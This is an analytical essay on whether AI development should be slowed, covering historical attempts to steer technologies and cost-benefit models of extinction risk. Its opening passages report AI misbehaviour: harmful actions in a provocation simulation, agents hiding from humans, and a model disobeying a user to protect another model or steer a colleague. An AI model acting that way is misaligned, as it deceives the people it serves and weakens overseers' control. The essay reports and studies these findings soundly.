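The evidence weakens the claim that only the user matters. It also weakens the idea that governments need to punish only misuse, because the shopkeeper didn't misuse anything. Somebody has to look for bad tendencies before a model reaches customers, or pay for the damage afterwards. A government could require either without slowing the industry much.

Anthropic's account of its own training gives some support for going slower. By spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company seems to have missed these flaws because it was moving too quickly, though better automatic checks might also have caught them.

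Accelerationists can argue that the best remedy for a bad model may be the next one, since the rate of harmful actions fell from 80% with Mythos 5 to 30% with its successors in a simulation designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the number of harmful actions can still rise if people use the newer models more. At those rates, 100 runs of Mythos 5 would produce 80 harmful actions, while 1,000 runs of a successor would produce 300. Ordinary use should produce far lower rates, but growth in use could cancel an improvement there too.

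People can also reject the tool view without wanting a slowdown. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". It also opposes slowing down defensive AI while adversaries speed up their attacks.

### What would change people's minds

Critics of the neutral-tool view should become less worried if these failures disappear once people set solvable tasks, state clear limits and remove flawed training tasks. The improvement would have to last as models become more capable and extend to situations the developers hadn't prepared for. Anthropic hasn't yet found a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, so it can't be sure it has removed the problem. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's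 planned fixes address the causes.

Defenders would have more reason to worry if models kept breaking rules after careful training or pursued goals unrelated to their tasks. Anthropic found no such goals in its four incidents and no attempts to evade oversight. At Hugging Face, METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans, though it couldn't rule out stronger ones. But Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes cases in which a model disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human colleague. If such behavior also became common outside tests, it would be much harder to treat as a fixable training fault.

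Neither kind of finding would settle how fast AI development should go. To answer that, researchers would have to compare similar models that were given different amounts of time for checking before release, and measure how much harm each caused in ordinary use.

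## Can the course of technology be steered?

Researchers can get more time to check AI models only if somebody can make the companies slow down. Technological determinism is the view that nobody really can, because technology follows its own course and human choices barely alter it. If it is true, Buterin's choice between paths and Amodei's pacing proposals are a waste of effort, and critics can't blame accelerationists for failing to steer AI.

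Steering can mean stopping a technology, delaying it, or redirecting it into safer forms. The evidence that people can delay and redirect technologies is much better than the evidence that they can stop one for good.

### The claim that the future is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend determinism on behalf of their start-up, Mechanize, which wants to automate all jobs. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in the stream, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

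Part of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones, so we would still have telephones without Bell. Kelly (2010) had already suggested that if we could replay history, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, money and tax officials, although their civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

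They also argue that competition puts a country at too great a disadvantage if it refuses a technology that has no substitute. Nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal and gas can replace it, but nothing can replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. AI could raise productivity in nearly every job, so a country that rejected it would soon fall far behind.

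Finally, they think people have rarely given up a very useful technology permanently. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They discount human cloning, an apparent exception, because they say it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

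The simultaneous inventions show that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that laws and prices make no difference. Hall and Héroult could both expect to patent their process and sell the metal. If the United States and France had banned aluminium, both men might have worked on something else. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out technologies that were never invented because no one would pay for them.

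Some outcomes depended on who had influence. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says that refrigerators can run on gas, but most homes have electric ones because the electricity industry swayed consumers decades ago. The Aztecs' lack of steel, horses and ocean-going ships helped the Spanish conquer them, so "roughly the same technologies" can still leave room for very different futures. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, collects other surprising differences between premodern societies, though it is unclear how much they apply to a world where everyone reads the same research papers.

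Barnett and colleagues also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", which is most of what Amodei is asking for. Their essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable". But if a few engineers can bring full automation forward by a year, other people can presumably delay it by as much. Mechanize's founders think a delay would be bad because automation will bring cures and abundance. They may be right, but that would make steering harmful rather than impossible.

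### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave a less sweeping reason for doubt in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

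His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it couldn't have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Today the smog is well known, but changing how people use cars is harder because whole cities depend on driving.

Each side of the AI debate relies on one half of this dilemma. Verdon wants no rules until people understand the technology, and his critics reply that by then it may be too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) supports the critics with the example of a pandemic, in which lockdowns work best before anyone has complete information. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, and a lockdown that would have contained the original 100 may do little by then. But a government that locks down at every sign of illness will also do a lot of damage.

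Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A hospital that tries an AI receptionist but keeps its human ones can reverse the decision next month, which it couldn't do if it had sacked them and redesigned the building. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping options open costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. Croy thinks we usually have partial knowledge, so it makes sense to keep at least some options that are easy to correct.

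The dilemma is also less severe in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine may do harm in a familiar way. For example, a factory can use a new process and still release smoke that regulators already understand. The article offers less hope for broad, loosely defined technologies, including AI. A law about "AI" might cover a spell checker and miss a dangerous program that its maker calls something else.

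### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms. Some of them worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up genes that cause cancer and then infect laboratory workers. On 26 July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause. According to *Trust in Science*, the proposed pause covered experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

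According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied with the pause in recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. The American government issued guidelines in July 1976. Risky experiments needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

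The scientists delayed and redirected the research, but stopped very little of it permanently. The fears turned out to be greatly overstated, and by about 1982 most of the oversight had gone. Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time, and in a foreword to his memoir the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they restricted the experiments that could have measured them. Rules about testing dangerous AI could have the same effect.

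Congress never passed a law on the subject and hardly needed to, because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Martin Cline of UCLA lost some of his grants after he tried an unauthorised treatment on two patients in 1980. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private companies followed the guidelines too. But there were few of these companies, and they had little to gain by refusing.

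AI companies don't depend on government grants, and a pause could cost them billions of dollars in sales. Investors and heads of state would also have to agree to it, not only scientists who know each other. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can delay their own work when they lose little by it, but weak evidence that AI companies would do so voluntarily.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had cooled refrigerators for more than forty years by 1974. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects us from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals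 the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

In this case, people did stop a profitable technology, and they did it late, when Collingridge thought change would be hardest. Companies had to redesign refrigerators and factories, and rich countries paid billions of dollars to help poorer ones switch. Many manufacturers also moved to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the planet, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

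The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a country couldn't stay out and take over the market. A similar rule for AI might allow sales of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections.

The main difference between CFCs and AI is that people wanted CFCs only for uses such as refrigeration, which other chemicals could also serve. Some uses of AI may have a similar substitute. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people could get most of the benefits they want, such as new medicines, from "Tool AI" that stays under human control, without building AGI. But a company that wants to replace its whole workforce, or an army that wants to outthink its enemy, wants the very abilities that Aguirre would forbid. AI's worst dangers are also harder to measure than the hole in the ozone layer.

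### Two readings of nuclear power

Utilities in the United States cancelled more than 100 of the reactors they had ordered, and for over thirty years after 1978 federal regulators didn't approve the construction of a new one. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of more than $30 billion. The French government, by contrast, decided in 1974 to build reactors as fast as possible, and within about two decades they supplied three-quarters of the country's electricity.

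One reading is that steering works. The physics was the same in France and the United States, but their governments made different choices and got very different nuclear power stations. Besides regulation, high interest rates and slower growth in demand also killed American projects, some before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although France had high interest rates too.

The other reading is that steering did a lot of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares deaths from nuclear accidents with deaths from coal power. Three Mile Island is projected to cause no deaths. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, so even the lower annual toll was more than three times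 Chernobyl's projected total.

The comparison leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who had to leave their homes around Chernobyl, but it is still damning, because people feared nuclear power, which made the news, and kept using a technology that killed more of them.

Both readings are right, I think, would be an easy verdict, but they support different conclusions about AI.

Engineers built backup systems and strict training into every Western nuclear plant, and that caution is part of why so few people died. The safety record therefore doesn't show that all the caution was pointless. The damage came from being cautious about reactors without being equally cautious about coal.

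Anyone who slows AI should therefore ask what people will use in the meantime. If a cautious rule keeps a good diagnostic system out of hospitals, patients will have to rely on the diagnoses of tired doctors. AI is also harder to restrict than nuclear power, because a reactor takes years to build and can't move, while anyone can copy a finished model in minutes.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. After the editing tool CRISPR made this much easier, scientists called in 2015 for restraint, much as Berg's group had done. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found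 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice.

Governments have forbidden only one use of CRISPR, making changes that children would inherit. The ban has done little harm so far, because most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. Doctors still use CRISPR on patients whose children won't inherit the changes, and regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023.

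Restraint on embryo editing may turn out to be only a delay. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study it. Barnett and colleagues' reply about cloning also applies here, since a country that edited its embryos today would wait twenty years for any advantage, while a company with a better AI model can profit from it the same week.

### Paying for a different direction

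Governments can redirect a technology without banning anything. Economists who study directed technical change assume that companies do research where they expect the most profit, so taxes and subsidies affect what companies invent as well as what they sell.

Suppose a carmaker expects to earn $500 million from a better petrol engine and $400 million from a better battery. It will work on the engine. If a fuel tax changes those figures to $420 million and $480 million, the carmaker will work on the battery instead. Its engineers then learn more about batteries, which makes the next battery project cheaper. After a while, batteries may be the better investment even if the government drops the tax.

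Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested whether fuel prices affect which technologies companies develop in a 2016 paper on car patents from 80 countries. When fuel prices were 10% higher, companies filed roughly 10% more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and fewer on combustion engines. Companies with a long history of combustion patents also tended to keep filing them, so early incentives matter.

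This is good evidence against the claim that people will develop the same technologies in the same order whatever they choose. It also bears on one of Mechanize's examples, in which Barnett and colleagues compare a vacuum cleaner, which helps a human cleaner, with a robot that replaces one. They expect the robot to outcompete the vacuum cleaner. It may well do so eventually, but American employers pay a payroll tax on a cleaner's wages and not on a robot, so the government is already influencing the result.

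Taxes work less well when nobody can measure the harm they are meant to reduce. A fuel tax is easy to design because every litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide. No one has a similar measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and a tax on computing power would fall on cancer research as well as on reckless experiments.

### The race with China

None of the four historical cases involved a technology that offered one country a quick, decisive advantage over another. The determinist argument is strongest for technologies that do offer one, so Barnett and colleagues choose nuclear weapons as the real test.

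Efforts to control weapons have a mixed record. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. Imperiale and Casadevall note that 188 states have joined the treaty banning biological weapons, and that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty took effect in 1975. But the treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

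A country can delay its own AI without a treaty and stay ahead if its lead is longer than the delay. A safety law that slows American companies by six months would leave them ahead if they lead by eight months, but behind if they lead by three. Longer delays need an agreement and a way to detect cheating. Aguirre proposes counting computing power, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. This would work less well if researchers learned to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

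American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans call the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

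After a second meeting, in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

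At most, this limits one use of AI. It doesn't stop or delay anything, and nobody can check whether either army complies. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit any missiles either, but the two countries signed their first treaty limiting them nine years later. The talks are weak evidence that the rivals can steer AI together, though they count against the idea that neither would discuss it.

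### Lawsuits and local votes

Americans have also tried to steer AI through the courts, in opposite directions. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Even if the subscribers lose, the case gives companies a reason to avoid discussing a joint delay without government permission.

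On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Stopping a technology is a lot to expect from a consumer protection law, and even a complete victory wouldn't bind developers in China.

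Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A case like this has a better chance of redirecting AI. If carelessness becomes expensive, companies will spend more on safeguards, just as carmakers facing high fuel prices spent more on batteries. All three cases are recent, so they are better evidence of what people want from the courts than of how the courts will rule.

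Voters have had quicker results. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to limit data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes can stop a particular building, but the company can usually put it somewhere else. If enough towns refuse, the delays could add up, as they did for nuclear power. But the voters were mostly deciding what gets built near them, and they can't tell whether the data centre they reject would have trained a dangerous model or handled a hospital's appointments. Such votes may therefore slow AI a little without making it safer.

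## Does delay cost more than haste?

Slowing AI without making it safer would be a mistake. If AI can cure diseases, patients would wait longer for cures and some could die waiting. Andreessen calls such deaths a form of murder. But if hurrying raises the chance that AI kills everyone, it endangers those patients too. To choose between delay and haste, people need to know how many patients would die because of a delay and how much danger it would remove.

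### The argument from past progress

Accelerationists often start with past gains in health. In 1800 about four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Life expectancy at birth has risen from roughly 30 years to 73. Better farming, clean water, vaccines and antibiotics brought about much of this improvement, and some of them frightened people at first. In 1802 a British cartoonist drew cows growing out of patients who had been vaccinated against smallpox.

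Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, sees no reason to think humanity would be better off if Britain had been far more cautious about the Industrial Revolution. He adds that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks an AI pause would mostly interrupt that learning.

This history is good evidence against a general fear of new things, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

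In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (good inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity has drawn many balls and no black ones. But if 3% of the balls were black, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing 100 without seeing one. A hundred safe inventions are therefore decent evidence that black balls are rarer than 3%, but they can't show that there are none.

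That calculation also assumes that new inventions are as safe as old ones. Nielsen doubts this in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). In his model, deeper understanding gives ordinary people and small groups more power both to help and to hurt others. Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway but was no threat to humanity as a whole. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted weapons that would kill nearly everyone and failed to get them, but Nielsen thinks developing such weapons would be far easier today.

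He worries that somebody will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple set of instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. No one knows of such a recipe, but hardly anyone in 1900 would have believed that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city. During the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who knew a lot about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

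If Nielsen is right, technology could improve life for centuries and then end it, so its good record doesn't rule out a terrible future. He thinks people will probably discover a recipe for such a disaster one day, but he leaves out the detailed argument because it would be much longer than the rest of his essay. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better feel for what might be hidden in nature. Without the detailed argument, these opinions are a fairly weak reason to expect disaster. But since disaster is possible, accelerationists can't rely only on the history of vaccines and lifts. They also need some reason to think that AI won't help people find such a recipe, or that defences will come first.

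Nielsen also thinks people focus too much on whether AI will obey. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it belonged to a doomsday cult. Barnett agrees that AI's usefulness and danger have the same source, but he is more hopeful. He argues that an AI able to build the molecular machines that some people fear could also use them to cure ageing.

### A break-even calculation

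About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent a share s of one year's deaths, but would add r to the chance of human extinction. If we count only people alive today, the expected gain equals the expected loss when:

r × 8.2 billion = s × 60 million

r = 0.73% × s

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, developing it a year sooner is worth it only if doing so adds less than about 0.37 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Even if AI could prevent every death, the limit would be 0.73 points.

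AI doesn't have to save anyone in its first year for s to be large. Suppose each new cure needs eight years of trials. If AI arrives in 2029 instead of 2030, patients still get the cures a year earlier, in 2037 instead of 2038. But if hospitals and regulators are so slow that the cures arrive in 2038 either way, the earlier start saves nobody and s is zero.

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the threshold. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, so a cure for one disease might give them another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The threshold then falls from 0.37% to about 0.09%. If AI cured ageing, the patients it saved might live for many centuries, but so might everyone else. Extinction would then destroy far more years of life too, and the threshold would return to about 0.37%.

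The threshold falls much further, to about 0.03%, if we also count 100 billion people who might be born over the next thousand years, because extinction would then mean losing about 108 billion lives instead of 8.2 billion.

The longer the delay, the more risk is worth accepting to avoid it. Getting AI ten years sooner would justify ten times as much risk as getting it one year sooner, or about 3.7 percentage points if AI prevents half of all deaths. If the alternative is never to build advanced AI, everyone alive today will die anyway, and a person who cares only about living people might accept a very large risk. Much of the disagreement in the formal literature comes from comparing building AI now with never building it, while most of the political debate is about whether to build it now or a few years later.

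### Whether future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an argument that sounds accelerationist. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. By that estimate, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

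But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars could support people for one billion years, starting ten million years late would waste 1% of that time, which is the same expected loss as a 1% chance of extinction. He says reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that measure, a pause of a year or two loses so little that it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk at all.

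Barnett rejects this argument as a reason to slow AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, but an AI that did so could go on to build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies. Barnett thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not the loss of the whole future that Bostrom had in mind.

The reply works only if a civilisation of machines would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI systems would be conscious, because he sees nothing special about biological brains. He may be right, but conscious machines could be miserable, or spend a billion years on something worthless. Bostrom would count either outcome as an existential catastrophe, even though intelligent life had survived.

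Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree even about what a housing law will do over twenty years. This is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future, but the long-term effects of human extinction are easier to predict than those of a housing law, because no later generations would be born. It is harder to know whether a delay would permanently lower the risk of extinction or only postpone it, and Barnett is right that people who want a delay should have to show that the reduction would last.

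He doesn't oppose every delay. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The break-even calculation mostly supports him. Ten points of risk are worth 820 million lives on average, far more than die in a year. One point is worth 82 million, while about 600 million people die in a decade, so the ten-year delay would be a mistake if AI could prevent more than about 14% of those deaths. (Barnett puts the deaths in a decade at nearly a billion, which is too high at the current rate.)

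Governments rarely follow Bostrom's argument to its conclusion. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that it would justify reducing existential risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, so a democratic government can't use it to set policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. People can therefore reject Bostrom's enormous numbers and still want much more caution.

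### How much extra wealth is worth

Cures are only part of what accelerationists promise, and Andreessen puts more weight on growth. The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much risk of extinction growth could justify. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life becomes too valuable to gamble with:

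value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. People should therefore use the AI for a while and stop when they are rich enough for the left side to reach 10.

How long people in the model should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk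 of extinction.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, and they should never start, whatever the value of gamma. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the model is not a basis for deciding what to do, but it does show how much the decision depends on numbers that nobody knows.

In his second model, the risk comes all at once when people first use the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

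| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The acceptable risk in the middle column is only 7%, even with infinite wealth, because money can raise wellbeing only so far. When gamma is 2 and a person's wellbeing today counts as 6, no amount of money can raise it above 7, so nobody should take more than a one-in-seven chance of death for that gain. Ordinary growth would provide part of the gain without AI, which halves that maximum.

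Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises above 25% even for cautious people. The best case for hurrying is therefore medical, and Andreessen's hopes for endless growth add little to it.

Jones also found that caring more about the future can make people accept more risk. With very little discounting of the future, gamma at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives but rises to 91% if it does, because all future generations would live longer too. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If AI would arrive ten years later anyway, nearly all of those generations would live longer either way, and only people who died during the delay would miss out.

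An accelerationist could support spending money to reduce AI risk without delaying any models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from an estimate, implied by Americans' choices, that a life is worth about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even if we give no weight to future generations.

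### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the possibility that AI becomes safer while people wait. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the models to include it. A year later Houlden found an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some cases.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest treatment of this question. This time he sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people alive today. He had already written in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, so the paper is less of a reversal than it looks.

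Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and he objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

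Delaying superintelligence can save lives if safety research makes the launch less risky. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, which saves 2% of people on average. But in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2%. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

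Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left and gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. The actual rate is about 0.73%, because most people are young or middle-aged. If we put that rate into his model, the best delay at a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to more than eleven years. A constant 0.73% is too low in the long run, since the people alive today will get older, so the best delay is probably somewhere in between. Even so, this one assumption makes his case for haste look considerably stronger than it is.

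The results also change if people care less about the distant future than about next year. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once if people don't discount the future, but never to launch if they discount it by 3% a year.

Bostrom's advice is more cautious than a reader might expect from the 97% figure. He thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Amodei gives a similar reason for pacing now rather than in 2023. The plan has a practical weakness, because a company that has just won a race to AGI may have rivals a few months behind and therefore a reason not to pause.

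The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom adds that the best date comes sooner if we give extra weight to people who are badly off, as many theories of justice do. But people don't always see their own interests this way. Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

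The selfish interests of the people in charge may matter more than anyone else's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. An ageing billionaire who hopes to live for centuries might therefore launch a system that his grandchildren would want him to delay.

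In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom hadn't made it clear enough how much his conclusions depend on ignoring future people. Another replied that governments usually take an even narrower view. Like Bostrom's model, they give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia, but they also care relatively little about living people in other countries. That is how governments behave, but few people think they are right to ignore foreigners.

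Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could make things worse. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to try another. Any of these could raise the risk, and people would then lose both the cures and the safety.

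### The same choice under each theory

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if companies launch it now, and an 8% chance if they wait five years. *Astronomical Waste* implies that waiting is obviously right, since reducing the risk by two percentage points is worth millions of years of delay. Someone who counts only living people, as Barnett does, would compare the 164 million expected lives saved by the lower risk with the 300 million people who will die in those five years. On that view, waiting is better unless launching AI now could prevent more than about 55% of those deaths.

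In Jones's second model, with gamma at 2, risks of 10% and 8% are both too high if AI brings only wealth, but both are acceptable if it also doubles lifespans. In Bostrom's 2026 model, without discounting, people should launch AI now, because he expects it to end ageing and many people would die waiting for it.

If waiting five years lowered the risk to 2% instead, it would save 656 million lives on average, more than the number of people who will die in that time. Barnett should then prefer to wait even if AI could prevent every death. People who disagree completely about future generations could therefore agree about a delay if they knew it worked.

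### What else speed costs

Moving fast can do harm even if nobody dies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the cost of adjusting to a new technology rises with its speed. Their example is the China shock, when many American factory towns lost their main employers because of a rapid increase in Chinese imports.

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 translators, 40 retire or change careers each year. If AI takes over their work in 25 years, no one has to lose a job, because employers can stop hiring. If AI takes over in five years, 200 leave on their own and 800 lose their jobs, even though the technology is the same.

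Institutions also have trouble keeping up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological progress of the past century happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. AI advisers could help with such decisions, but people would still have to read the advice and agree with each other.

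Cunningham and colleagues, like Buterin, worry that a small lead in AI could become a huge gap in power. They add that rapid progress leaves less time to build safeguards against AI that pursues the wrong goals.

Most of these harms are small compared with tens of millions of deaths. A government can support 800 translators while they look for other work, but it can't bring back a patient who died waiting for a cure. Concentrated power is more serious, because a group that used a temporary lead to take control of a country might keep it for generations. If haste makes such a takeover noticeably more likely, the calculation should include that risk as well as extinction.

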